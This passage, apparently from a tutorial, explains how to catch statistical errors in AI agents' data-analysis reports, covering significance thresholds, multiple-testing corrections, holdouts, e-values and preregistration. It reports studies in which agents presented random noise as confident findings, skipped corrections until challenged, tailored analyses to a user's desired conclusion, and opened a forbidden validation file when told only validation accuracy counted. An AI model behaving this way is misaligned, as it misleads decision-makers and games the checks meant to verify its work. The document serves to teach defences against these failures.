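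McShane and colleagues also warned the models with the American Statistical Association's principle that conclusions should not depend only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, but this didn't help. With the warning, GPT-4o chose drug A 10 times instead of 31 at p = 0.051, and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 17 times instead of 100. The reasoning model o3-mini showed the same sharp drop once p passed 0.05. These models are all old now, so the study doesn't show how current agents behave. A company can easily repeat the test by giving its own agent the same result with p = 0.049 and p = 0.051 and comparing the two summaries.

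*Applied Statistics Requires Scientific Context* (2026) distinguishes between using a p-value as a continuous measure of evidence and using it in a decision rule with an error rate chosen in advance. A decision rule makes sense if a manager has to act, but the threshold should depend on the consequences of a wrong decision. For example, changing the color of a button needs less evidence than changing every customer's price.

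Significance thresholds can also make groups appear to differ when there is little evidence that they do. Suppose an agent reports that a discount raised spending in the north (p = 0.016) but not in the south (p = 0.23). The estimated increases are $24 and $12, each with a standard error of $10. The difference between them is $12, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ $14, so p ≈ 0.40. This is almost no evidence that the discount worked better in the north. To claim that two groups respond differently, the agent has to test the difference between their effects.

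*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an agent that made the more basic mistake of reading high p-values as a sign of strong significance.

### Taking "not significant" as "no effect"

*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) says the most dangerous error in reading clinical trials is to conclude that an effect is absent because the result is non-significant. This error is common. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) cites a survey of abstracts in three leading psychology journals, in which researchers had concluded that there was no effect for 72% of the non-significant findings they mentioned.

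Language models have made a cruder version of the error. In another of McShane and colleagues' questions, one group of patients lived for an average of 8.2 months and the other for 7.5, and the models had to pick the best summary. In 1,566 of 3,000 trials, Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the averages were no different. When each answer option began by saying it was only about the patients in the study, the number fell to 776. An agent may describe a difference more accurately if the user asks for the recorded averages separately from any conclusion about customers in general.

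The remedy is to compare the interval with the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose the manager would change the company's pricing only for a difference of at least $50 in either direction.

| 95% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| $60 to $110 | A difference large enough to matter |
| $10 to $110 | A real difference that may be too small to matter |
| $5 to $40 | A real difference, but too small to matter |
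| −$20 to $30 | No difference large enough to matter |
| −$19 to $139 | Inconclusive |

The last row is sentence 2. Reporting that both plans bring in the same amount would be as wrong as reporting a significant difference.

An agent needs an equivalence test to support a claim that two groups are the same. The analyst sets a margin in advance and concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. The interval is 90% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each at the 5% level. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of Google's model Gemma 4, used this method. None of its effects passed, but failing the test does not prove that an effect is large.

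For sentence 2, the 90% interval runs from −$6 to $126, well past a margin of ±$50. With only 50 customers on each plan, the interval extends about $66 on either side of the estimate, so the test could not have established equivalence even if the two averages had been identical.

If only one direction matters, a non-inferiority test is enough. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compared AI agents with skilled people at working out what unfamiliar software does. The null hypothesis was that an agent's score was at least one point below the top human group's, so rejecting it meant any shortfall was smaller than one point. A manager could use the same test to check that a cheaper support process is at most five minutes slower.

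### Trivial effects in large tables

In a large enough table, almost any difference is statistically significant. Suppose a company has a million customers on each plan, their spending has a standard deviation of $200, and annual customers spend $1 more on average. The standard error is 200 × √(2/1,000,000) ≈ $0.28, so t ≈ 3.5 and p ≈ 0.0004, but the difference is only 0.005 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The $60 difference in sentence 2 is 60 times as large, but isn't significant because it comes from only 100 customers.

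An agent that ranks its findings by p-value will therefore put the $1 difference first. Ranking by effect size alone doesn't solve the problem, since small groups often produce large differences by chance. The agent should give the difference in dollars with its interval, here $0.45 to $1.55, so the manager can compare it with the cost of acting on it. Across a million customers, a $1 difference is worth $1 million a year. But if switching a customer to an annual plan costs $5, the difference is too small to justify the switch in the first year, even if the plan caused all of it.

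## Correcting for the number of comparisons

Sentence 3 of the made-up report reads, "Five of the 20 attributes we examined are significantly linked to renewal." Suppose the log shows one test per attribute, each on the right rows and with a suitable method. The five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.03 and 0.04, and the other 15 are above 0.05. Any of the five would be significant if it were the only test. But the agent ran 20 tests and named only the attributes that passed, so the reader sees results selected for their low p-values.

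When there is no real effect, a test has a 95% chance of staying above 0.05. If m tests are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 multiplied by itself m times, which gives:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

| Number of tests | 1 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false positive | 5% | 23% | 64% | 72% | 99.4% |

Attributes that overlap, such as the number of users and the number of licenses, tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive. The overlap doesn't change the average number of false positives, which would be 20 × 0.05 = 1 if none of the 20 attributes mattered.

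With 20 independent tests and no real links, five or more would pass only about 0.3% of the time, so some of the five links that passed are probably real. But the manager doesn't know which ones, and if all five attributes measure company size in different ways, a single coincidence could have produced all five links.

### A search through random data

In *The era of the statisticAIn?* (2026), Adam Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behaviors, all random noise, and asked Claude Code whether the data contained any interesting patterns. Claude answered that more educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). Postgraduates didn't quite fit the pattern, and Claude suggested they might have more flexible schedules.

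Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many comparisons Claude had made. Claude replied that it had run about 25 tests, corrected the p-value to 0.019 × 25 = 0.475 and withdrew the finding. It also said that the p = 0.007 it had reported for a comparison of two education groups wasn't independent evidence, because it had picked the two most extreme groups after seeing the pattern.

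In a fresh session with the same data, Claude reported three different patterns just as confidently. It said that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001), that the relationship between screen time and physical activity depended on age, and that this relationship also depended on occupation. It also explained why each pattern mattered, for example for public health messages about screen time.

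Correcting for 25 tests would not have removed the difference between women and men, because 0.0001 × 25 is 0.0025. The six behaviors form 15 pairs with each other and 30 with the demographic characteristics. If Claude had tested all 45 pairs, noise would produce a p-value this small in only about one dataset in 220. The result may have been a rare accident, but Claude may also have searched much more widely, used an unsuitable test or misreported the number. Kucharski's post doesn't include the code, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right. The first session's count is also doubtful, because Claude said it had examined all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons, yet it counted about 25 tests and called p = 0.019 the strongest result.

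Kucharski's anecdote shows that an agent can present noise as a finding, and that it may be able to correct for multiple tests but not do so until someone asks. One anecdote can't show how often this happens. This one also doesn't show that challenging an agent separates true findings from false ones, because the data contained no true effect that Claude might have wrongly withdrawn. Larger tests suggest that the problem is common. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked four current agents for one compelling finding from simulated data with no effects. The agents led with a significant result in 54–98% of cases.

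### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg, step by step

The Bonferroni correction makes the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests:

1. Count the tests, m.
2. Divide 0.05 by m.
3. Keep the findings whose p-values are at or below the result.

For sentence 3 the limit is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, so only the attribute with p = 0.001 passes. Multiplying each p-value by 20 and comparing the result with 0.05, as Claude did for Kucharski, gives the same answer.

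The method works because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If each of twenty tests has a 0.25% chance of a false positive, the chance of getting any false positives is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. But the stricter threshold also makes the analyst miss more real effects. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 threshold has only about 41% power at 0.0025.

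Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict method. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false (counted as zero when there are no findings). To keep that rate at or below 5%:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them from 1 to m.
2. Give the p-value with rank i a limit of (i / m) × 0.05.
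3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Keep that finding and every finding with a smaller p-value.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Passes Benjamini-Hochberg | Passes Bonferroni (0.0025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0075 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.0100 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.0125 | No | No |

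The other 15 attributes fail because no limit is higher than 0.05. So five findings pass without a correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg and one with Bonferroni.

An analyst can easily get step 4 wrong by starting at the smallest p-value and stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. If the second p-value were 0.006, it would exceed its limit of 0.005, but the analyst should still keep it because the third is within its limit.

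The limits come from comparing the expected number of false positives with the number of findings. If the analyst accepts every p-value up to 0.007, 20 tests produce at most 20 × 0.007 = 0.14 false positives on average. This gives three findings, so the ratio of expected false positives to findings is 0.14 / 3, or 4.7%. Accepting every p-value up to 0.04 adds two findings but raises the expected false positives to 0.8 and the ratio to 0.8 / 5, or 16%. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure yields as many findings as possible while keeping this ratio at or below 5%.

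Benjamini and Hochberg's proof assumes that the tests of attributes with no real link are independent. Statisticians later extended the proof to many kinds of positive correlation, but Bonferroni is safer if nobody knows how the tests are related.

### Choosing between the two corrections

An uncorrected p-value is appropriate for a question that someone asked before seeing the data. If the manager's request had named one attribute and the agent had tested it in one planned way, that result could be reported without a correction for the other 19 attributes.

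The Bonferroni correction suits a reader who needs every finding on the list to be true. A manager who will build an expensive retention program around one attribute is such a reader, because a single false positive could waste the whole budget.

Benjamini-Hochberg suits a reader who can tolerate a few false findings if most are real, such as a manager who wants a shortlist of attributes to investigate. A false lead there takes up only some of an analyst's time. The 5% is an average over many such lists, so it doesn't mean that each of the three attributes has a 95% chance of being real.

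The choice of correction method can change a study's conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalyzed a trial that compared two drug treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. The trial's report gave 15 comparisons of deaths and other events after treatment, without correction, and nine had p-values below 0.05. The p-value for deaths in hospital was 0.0095, the fourth smallest. This is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini-Hochberg limit of 0.0133, so only the Benjamini-Hochberg method supports the claim that one treatment reduced deaths.

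A better version of sentence 3 would be:

"We tested 20 attributes. Three are linked to renewal after correction for the number of tests (false discovery rate 5%), and one of these also passes the stricter Bonferroni correction."

The agent should name the three attributes and give the size of each link. The attributes with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04 can go in an appendix with the 15 others.

### Counting the tests in the log

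Both corrections depend on m, and the reader should get it from the execution log, not from the report. An agent that writes "the 20 attributes we examined" may have examined each of them several times. The count should include:

- every comparison that returned a p-value. One loop can run 20 tests, and one regression can print 20 p-values, so the reader should count results instead of commands.
- every subgroup. Testing 20 attributes among all customers, then among annual customers and then among monthly customers makes 60 tests.
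- every discarded model. If the agent first defined renewal as renewing within 30 days and then switched to 90 days, each attribute had two chances to pass.
- every chart or table of averages that the agent looked at before deciding what to test.

The last item is the easiest to miss. Suppose an agent prints the renewal rates for all 20 attributes and tests only the one with the widest gap. The log contains a single p-value, but the agent has in effect picked the best of 20 tests, so its chance of a false positive is closer to 64% than to 5%. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) calls such comparisons implicit hypothesis tests. In its example, a researcher explores census data through a series of linked charts, then runs one t-test on a difference she noticed. *VizRec* (2018), a paper on chart-recommendation software, notes that an unlimited search will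 eventually find an "interesting" chart even in random data.

Looking at a chart only to learn what the data contain isn't a test. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories of graphical inference* (2021) points out that comparing chart viewing to multiple testing implies that people use charts for rough confirmation. An agent that has to report findings does use charts that way, so the reader should count every chart that could have led to a finding.

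Crashed runs and exact repeats don't count as comparisons, because they gave the agent no new chance to find something. Checks of a test's assumptions don't count as findings, although they may influence which test the agent reports.

A few extra tests can change the result. The table assumes that any test beyond the first 20 gave a p-value above 0.05.

| Tests in the log | Findings that pass Benjamini-Hochberg | Findings that pass Bonferroni |
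|---|---|---|
| 20 or 21 | 3 | 1 |
| 22 to 25 | 2 | 1 |
| 26 to 50 | 1 | 1 |
| More than 50 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent also tested the two plans separately, which makes 60 tests, none of the five attributes passes either correction.

### Tests the agent would have run on other data

*The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the American Statistical Association's principles for using p-values, says that researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored, all the analyses they ran and all the p-values they computed. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agrees but argues that even a complete count isn't enough, because the analyst might have made different choices if the data had been different.

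*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) gives the example of a researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a math test framed around health care and Republicans to do better on one framed around the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher might run only one test, on whichever group looks promising, and sincerely believe that it followed from the theory. But several different patterns would have counted as support, so the chance of a false positive is above 5%.

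An agent can do the same with sentence 3. It might notice a few very large accounts, decide that they skew the data, drop them and run one test per attribute. Dropping them may be reasonable. But if the agent would have kept them if they had strengthened the pattern, the 20 p-values in the log are too small, and a reader can't tell this from the log.

Gunsilius and colleagues calculate the effect of a mild version of this behavior. Suppose an agent has two possible analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value. The agent is then more likely to report the first analysis when its p-value is low, but doesn't always do so. If there is no effect, it reports the first analysis in 50% of all cases, and in 4.875% of all cases it reports that analysis with a p-value of 0.05 or less. So when the agent reports the first analysis, the false positive rate is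 4.875 / 50 = 9.75%, almost twice the nominal 5%.

Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on a p-value has to consider what the analyst would have done with other data, because a p-value by definition describes what would happen with other data. They acknowledge that it may seem unfair to criticize people for tests they never ran. What a human analyst would have done is mostly guesswork, but a company can rerun an agent on altered data and see what it does.

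The reader can check the log for decisions the agent made after seeing results, such as removing outliers, merging categories or changing the time window. If the opposite choice would also have been easy to justify, the reader should have the agent run that alternative and add it to the count of comparisons. *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) considers this kind of sensitivity analysis alongside stricter thresholds, preregistration and abandoning this style of testing.

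### When the count is uncertain

Agents' own counts of tests vary widely. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-Sol a well-known survey of 410 fast-food restaurants and asked whether a rise in the minimum wage had affected employment. The agent found an effect with p = 0.027, counted 26 tests and corrected the p-value to 0.70. When the researchers reran it on random subsets of 150 restaurants, its counts ranged from 6 to 194. In 200 runs on the full survey with the state labels shuffled, the counts ranged from 12 to 1,252.

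No single number of comparisons would have been the right one to correct for. In 25–36% of the reruns on subsets, the agent chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26, so the list didn't cover everything it might have reported. But many of the 26 were slight variations on the same comparison, and Bonferroni-type corrections are too strict for tests that overlap so much. Gunsilius and colleagues instead estimated how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on getting a good result, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.053.

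The log may also be incomplete, because it usually covers only one session. A user who didn't like the first answer may have started another session, as Kucharski did on purpose, and neither session's count would include the other's tests.

When the number of tests is uncertain, an analyst can work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. Under Bonferroni, a finding remains significant at the 0.05 level for up to 0.05 / p tests, which is 50 tests for p = 0.001 but only seven for p = 0.007. If the log shows between 30 and 45 tests, the first finding is significant and the second is not, whatever the exact number.

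The best solution is a fresh sample. The manager can take the five attributes from sentence 3, have the agent finalize the code for five tests, and run it on customers whose renewals come due next quarter. The number of tests is then five, whatever happened during the original search, and the Bonferroni limit is 0.01. A pattern that arose by chance among the old customers has no tendency to reappear among the new ones. The new sample has to be large enough to detect a link of the size that matters, or a real link may fail the test. *VizRec* calls an independent sample the simplest and safest method, but impractical for every pattern in a long search because data are limited. A company that can't wait for new customers can set some rows aside for these tests before the agent starts.

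Without fresh data to test the finding on, the agent should label it "exploratory" and say why, because a manager learns little from the word alone. For example, the label could read "This finding is exploratory because the agent made at least 60 comparisons, and the link does not pass a correction for that number." The manager can then investigate the attribute further, but shouldn't spend much money on it yet.

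Readers may have to search the report for the corrected p-value. In the simulated data with no effects, GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 corrected at least 96% of their significant main findings without being told to, while GPT-6-Luna corrected 58%. But only 7–25% of those reports, depending on the model, gave the corrected p-value in the opening, so a manager who reads just the first paragraph will usually see the uncorrected one.

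## Limiting false findings while the agent is still searching

The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections apply to a complete list of tests and assume that the results did not influence which tests were included. An agent that is still searching violates this assumption because it uses each result to decide what to try next.

Suppose a company records 20 customer attributes that are pure noise. The agent tests each one against renewal, then combines all 20 into a "renewal index" by adding the attributes that correlated positively with renewal in the data and subtracting those that correlated negatively. Every chance correlation then strengthens the index's correlation with renewal. If the attributes are independent, the index's z-score is about √20 times the average absolute z-score of the 20 attributes, which is about 0.80 for noise. That gives 4.47 × 0.80 ≈ 3.6, or p ≈ 0.0004. The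 log contains 21 tests, so the Bonferroni limit is 0.05 / 21 ≈ 0.0024, and the index's p-value falls below it in about 80% of such datasets.

The count of 21 is far too low. Twenty signs, each plus or minus, can form more than half a million different indexes, and the agent computed only the one that best fit the data. Nobody can list every test that an agent would have run if earlier results had been different, so it is more practical to control what the agent sees and when.

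### Testing once on rows the agent has not seen

The simplest way is to set some rows aside before the agent starts. In the example, the agent would build the index on half of the customers, and someone would test it once on the other half, the holdout. The coincidences in the first half don't recur in the second, so the test gives a false positive 5% of the time, however long the agent searched.

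All the rows for one customer must go into the same half, or the holdout will contain rows closely related to ones the agent has already used. The held-out file should also be stored where the agent can't open it.

A holdout reduces statistical power. A test that would detect an effect 80% of the time on the full table detects it only about 51% of the time on half of it, and the agent must also have noticed the effect in the other half. The alternative is to test on the full table with a Bonferroni correction, but if the search covered 20 attributes, that leaves only 41% power.

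If the agent sees how each of the 20 attributes did on the held-out customers and adjusts its index, those customers no longer provide an independent test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that repeatedly reusing a holdout this way easily leads to overfitting, and offers an algorithm that makes some reuse safe. The algorithm compares each result on the agent's half of the data with the same result on the holdout. If they roughly agree, it returns the number the agent already has. Otherwise it returns the holdout's number with random noise added, so the agent learns little about individual rows. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), this protection runs out after a number of wrong hypotheses that grows with the square of the holdout's size. The noise also makes the method better suited to very large tables than to a few hundred renewals.

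*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combined a logged search with a holdout. Claude Code, which could edit only one script, looked for a better way to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. A locked program scored each version on data up to 2016, and a log recorded whether the agent kept the version, discarded it or crashed. Shin collected the 2017–2025 data only after the search had ended, then used them to score the final method from each of three runs. The table compares the methods' forecast errors with those of a simple average of the forecasts.

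| Run | Versions tried | Error in the search data | Error in the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
| 2 | 228 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 201 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three gains shrank on the holdout, and run 3's disappeared, although it had looked better than run 1 during the search. The other two gains remain uncertain, because the holdout has only 36 quarters and the two methods' p-values against the simple average are 0.18 and 0.13.

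Shin told the agent not to combine the assigned method with others, but also encouraged radical approaches if progress stalled. The log shows when each run drifted from the assigned task and in what direction, which the final scores alone would not have shown.

Shin adds that the language model may have memorized the holdout years during training, even though the data weren't in its folder. This is less likely with a company's private renewal data, but an agent's saved notes from an earlier session could also leak the holdout data.

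### Fixing the analysis before each batch of results

A holdout keeps some rows out of the search. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, avoid this in randomized experiments by using each batch of results first as evidence and then as feedback:

1. The agent writes a program that predicts each customer's outcome from their earlier history, and the system locks it.
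2. The system reveals the outcomes of the next batch, and the locked program estimates the treatment effect in that batch. Nobody revises this estimate later.
3. The agent studies the batch and improves the program for the next one.
4. After the last batch, the system averages the estimates, giving larger batches more weight.

The predictions make the estimate more precise by removing differences between customers that are unrelated to the treatment. A poor program doesn't bias the result. The system locked it before anyone knew who was treated, so its errors are equal in both groups on average.

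The researchers tested this rule with eleven models, including Qwen3.5-9B and versions of Gemma 4. Each model analyzed 240 experiments in which the treatment had no effect. It had ten rounds to change its program, received the estimate and p-value in each round, and then reported to a product team whether the effect was significant.

| Procedure | False positives, by model | All models together |
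|---|---|---|
| Search on the full data, then choose an analysis to report | 9.6–12.5% | 11.1% |
| Lock each program before its batch | 5.4–7.9% | 6.8% |
| Rerun the locked programs on the full data and report the most significant | 8.8–12.1% | Not reported |
| Use the first program, with no search | Not reported | 7.5% |

Locking the analyses brought the rate of false findings down to that of an analysis with no search. Picking the best of the same programs afterwards brought the excess back, so the protection came from the order of events, not the quality of the programs. An "improved" analysis of all the batches together is therefore suspect, even if the agent first locked its analyses properly.

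The rate was above 5% even without any search, so the search can't explain why the locked rate was still above 5%. In a larger check with 2,000 random assignments, the 95% intervals from locked programs missed the true effect about 5% of the time, as they should, while the intervals from the most significant analysis missed it about 8% of the time.

Locking discards no data, and across twelve models the final intervals were 13–17% narrower than those from a plain comparison of the two groups. When the researchers instead set aside three of the ten batches for the search, the intervals were 2–7% wider than those from the plain comparison. Losing 30% of the data widens an interval by a factor of √(10/7), or about 20%, and the better programs offset only part of that.

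Another drawback is that the agent's earliest and weakest programs analyze the first batches. The company also has to decide in advance when to stop. The guarantee requires random assignment with known probabilities, so it doesn't cover sentence 3 of the made-up report, where nobody assigned the 20 attributes to customers. The manager can still use the timing rule by having the agent finalize its tests before each quarter's renewals come in. This gives a valid p-value each quarter, but the manager then needs a way to combine the p-values and decide when there is enough evidence.

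### Multiplying evidence until it is strong enough

An e-value is a measure of evidence designed for this purpose. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if there is no effect. It works like the payout on a $1 bet against the null hypothesis at fair or worse odds. A gambler who keeps reinvesting the winnings in such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, no matter how they decide when to stop. So if the product of the e-values reaches 20, the analyst can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that independent e-values remain valid when multiplied, while combining p-values during a search usually requires special corrections.

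Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER on this idea. Given a broad hypothesis, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", it repeats the following steps:

1. A design agent, which sees the tables' column names but not their contents, proposes a narrower test. One example is whether the gene's activity correlates with that of related genes across tissues.
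2. A second model checks whether the test is relevant to the main hypothesis and rejects it if not.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. It stops when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted false positive rate, or when it has used up its allowance of tests.

The conversion formula is:

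e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

Here κ (kappa) is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes in advance. With κ = 0.5, which matches the paper's worked example, the formula becomes e = 0.5 / √p. If there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5 / √p over that range is 1, as the definition requires.

Suppose the agent tests the link between one attribute and renewal in three successive quarters, with different customers each time.

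| Quarter | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 28.0 |

The product passes 20 in the third quarter, so the link is significant at the 5% level. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1 and shrinks the product, by half if the p-value is 1, so running more tests doesn't automatically help the agent.

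Being able to stop at any time reduces statistical power. A single test would need p ≤ 0.000625 to reach 20. The three quarters' product of 28 is equivalent to a p-value of 1/28, or 0.036. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, gives 0.0014, but it is valid only if the tests are independent and the analyst fixed their number in advance.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at α = 0.1, so the product had to reach only 10. They measured false positives on data with shuffled columns, and power on hypotheses that earlier research supported.

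| Hypotheses | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench (six fields) | 10.3% | 63.8% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59.1% |

POPPER's false positive rates were close to or below the intended 10%. Replacing the e-values with Fisher's method raised the rates to 17–31%. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians had error rates and power similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long. They worked on only 18 tasks, too few to show that POPPER performed as well as they did.

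The guarantee depends on three assumptions, and an agent can break any of them:

- If the main hypothesis is false, there must be no effect in any of the narrower tests either. Without the relevance check, false positives on the interleukin-2 hypotheses rose from 8% to 34%.
- Each p-value must be valid given everything the agent has already seen. Two tests on the same customers can repeat the same coincidence, and multiplying their e-values then counts it twice.
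- The decision to stop can depend only on the results so far.

In one false positive, the design agent proposed a reasonable test of whether variants near a gene affected immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked at the gene's activity in one type of white blood cell, found a tiny p-value and treated it as support for the hypothesis. The mathematics can't detect this kind of mistake, so the results depend heavily on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses reached 78%. Both Claude models are now old. In 128 failed runs, the most common problem was misreading a p-value (36%), followed by tests too weak to settle the question (28%).

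### A budget for false discoveries

POPPER limits the error for one hypothesis at a time. If an agent uses it to test 100 false hypotheses, POPPER may confirm as many as ten of them on average. For this reason, Huang and colleagues warn against treating confirmed hypotheses as true discoveries.

Benjamini-Hochberg limits the share of false findings, but it needs all the p-values before it can accept any. Online methods decide on each p-value as it arrives. They treat the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of it, and each discovery earns some back. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses a method called LORD, which sets the threshold for test number t as follows:

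threshold = γ(t) × W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γ(t − τ)

Here α is the target false discovery rate and W₀ is the starting budget. The sum runs over earlier discoveries, and τ is the number of the test that produced each one. The weights γ are fixed in advance, add up to at most 1 and shrink over time, starting with 0.0535, 0.0116 and 0.0099.

The five smallest p-values behind sentence 3 are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.03 and 0.04. If the agent tests them in that order with α = 0.05 and W₀ = 0.025, the first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.025 ≈ 0.0013, so the attribute with p = 0.001 passes. This discovery raises the second threshold to about 0.0016, but the attribute with p = 0.004 still fails, and so do the rest. Benjamini-Hochberg accepted three of the five. The order of testing also matters, because if the agent had tested two useless attributes first, the third threshold would have been 0.00025, and even p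 = 0.001 would have failed.

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true. Testing each at 0.05 detected 64% of the true ones (about 128) but also produced about 90 false findings, so 41% of the findings were false. LORD detected only 29% of the true ones (about 58), but just 1.1% of its findings were false. LORD was much stricter than the 5% target required, and other online methods can be less strict. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies one called SAFFRON, which uses the number of large p-values to estimate how many of the tested hypotheses are false and adjusts its thresholds accordingly.

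An agent that keeps its own budget may fail to update it, or may simply compare a p-value with 0.05. In Sargsyan's design, the agent writes the code that explores the data. A fixed program then loads separate validation data for each hypothesis, runs the test, applies the threshold and updates the budget, so the agent cannot run a test that isn't counted against the budget.

Sargsyan also built a sandbox in which the validation file doesn't exist while the agent's code is running. Sargsyan tested it by telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the file was and that only validation accuracy would count, then having it write programs. Every working program opened the file when run without the sandbox, but none could inside it. Programs written under ordinary instructions never tried to open the file. The published system doesn't yet run the sandbox automatically, so a company would have to connect the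 two.

A budget can't correct for invalid p-values. In one of Sargsyan's case studies, the system tested five ways of improving a classifier. A t-test that treated 30 overlapping samples as independent gave three p-values below 0.0001, and all three passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate validation data gave p-values between 0.125 and 1, and none passed.

Using separate validation data for each hypothesis requires a lot of data. With 1,000 held-out customers and five hypotheses, each test gets only 200 customers. In a second case study, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis, the system found all three real improvements and rejected both false ones, so the method works when there are enough data and the effects are large.

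### Preregistering an agent's analysis

All these designs fail if the agent has already seen the data used to test its findings. If the data are already in the company's database, a reader can't rule out that the agent saw them in an earlier, unlogged session. Preregistration prevents this problem by recording a dated plan before the data exist. To test sentence 3's five attributes on next quarter's renewals, the plan would specify the customers to include, the definition of renewal, the test and the threshold.

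Ordinary preregistration doesn't work when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling support tickets as angry or calm. The model is already available, so an analyst can try different prompts until the labels give the desired result, then register the prompt that produced it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the whole procedure and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

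They tested this on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. In one task, the models looked for AI-written text among 100 scientific reviews from 2020, which the researchers assume people wrote. In the other, they judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, where neither day was lower on average. False effects that a combination produced on one model did not recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the food logs. The researchers also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026 and ran it on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

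The 73% in the food-log result may mostly show the benefit of measuring again. The researchers counted an effect whenever a model picked the later day in at least 53% of cases. In 100 coin tosses, 53 or more heads come up about 31% of the time, so about 69% of effects produced by chance would vanish in a fresh set of tosses, which is close to the 73% reported.

Power was about the same as when the researchers remeasured with the original model. The main drawback is the wait, which would have averaged about two weeks between August 2025 and May 2026.

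### Whether reanalysis can replace a new experiment

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that statistical safeguards on existing data aren't enough. A data-analysis agent can only try another analysis of the same records, which usually adds another plausible explanation, whereas a coding agent can rule something out with each attempt by running its program to see whether it works. Fa and Culjak want researchers to treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until an experiment designed to refute them has failed to.

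In a demonstration, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no link. Both had to make defensible choices. The first agent reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for each extra 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second reported no association (p = 0.855).

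These results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent gave its estimate per unit. Converted to 10 units, its 95% interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was less precise, and the conflict comes partly from reading "not significant" as "no effect". The example still shows that an agent can choose its analysis to suit the conclusion its user wants.

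Fa and Culjak approve of how POPPER has agents try to refute a claim instead of building a case for it, but they object that its "experiments" are further analyses of stored data. If the records are biased, every test can inherit the bias, and neither e-values nor a holdout from the same records will reveal it.

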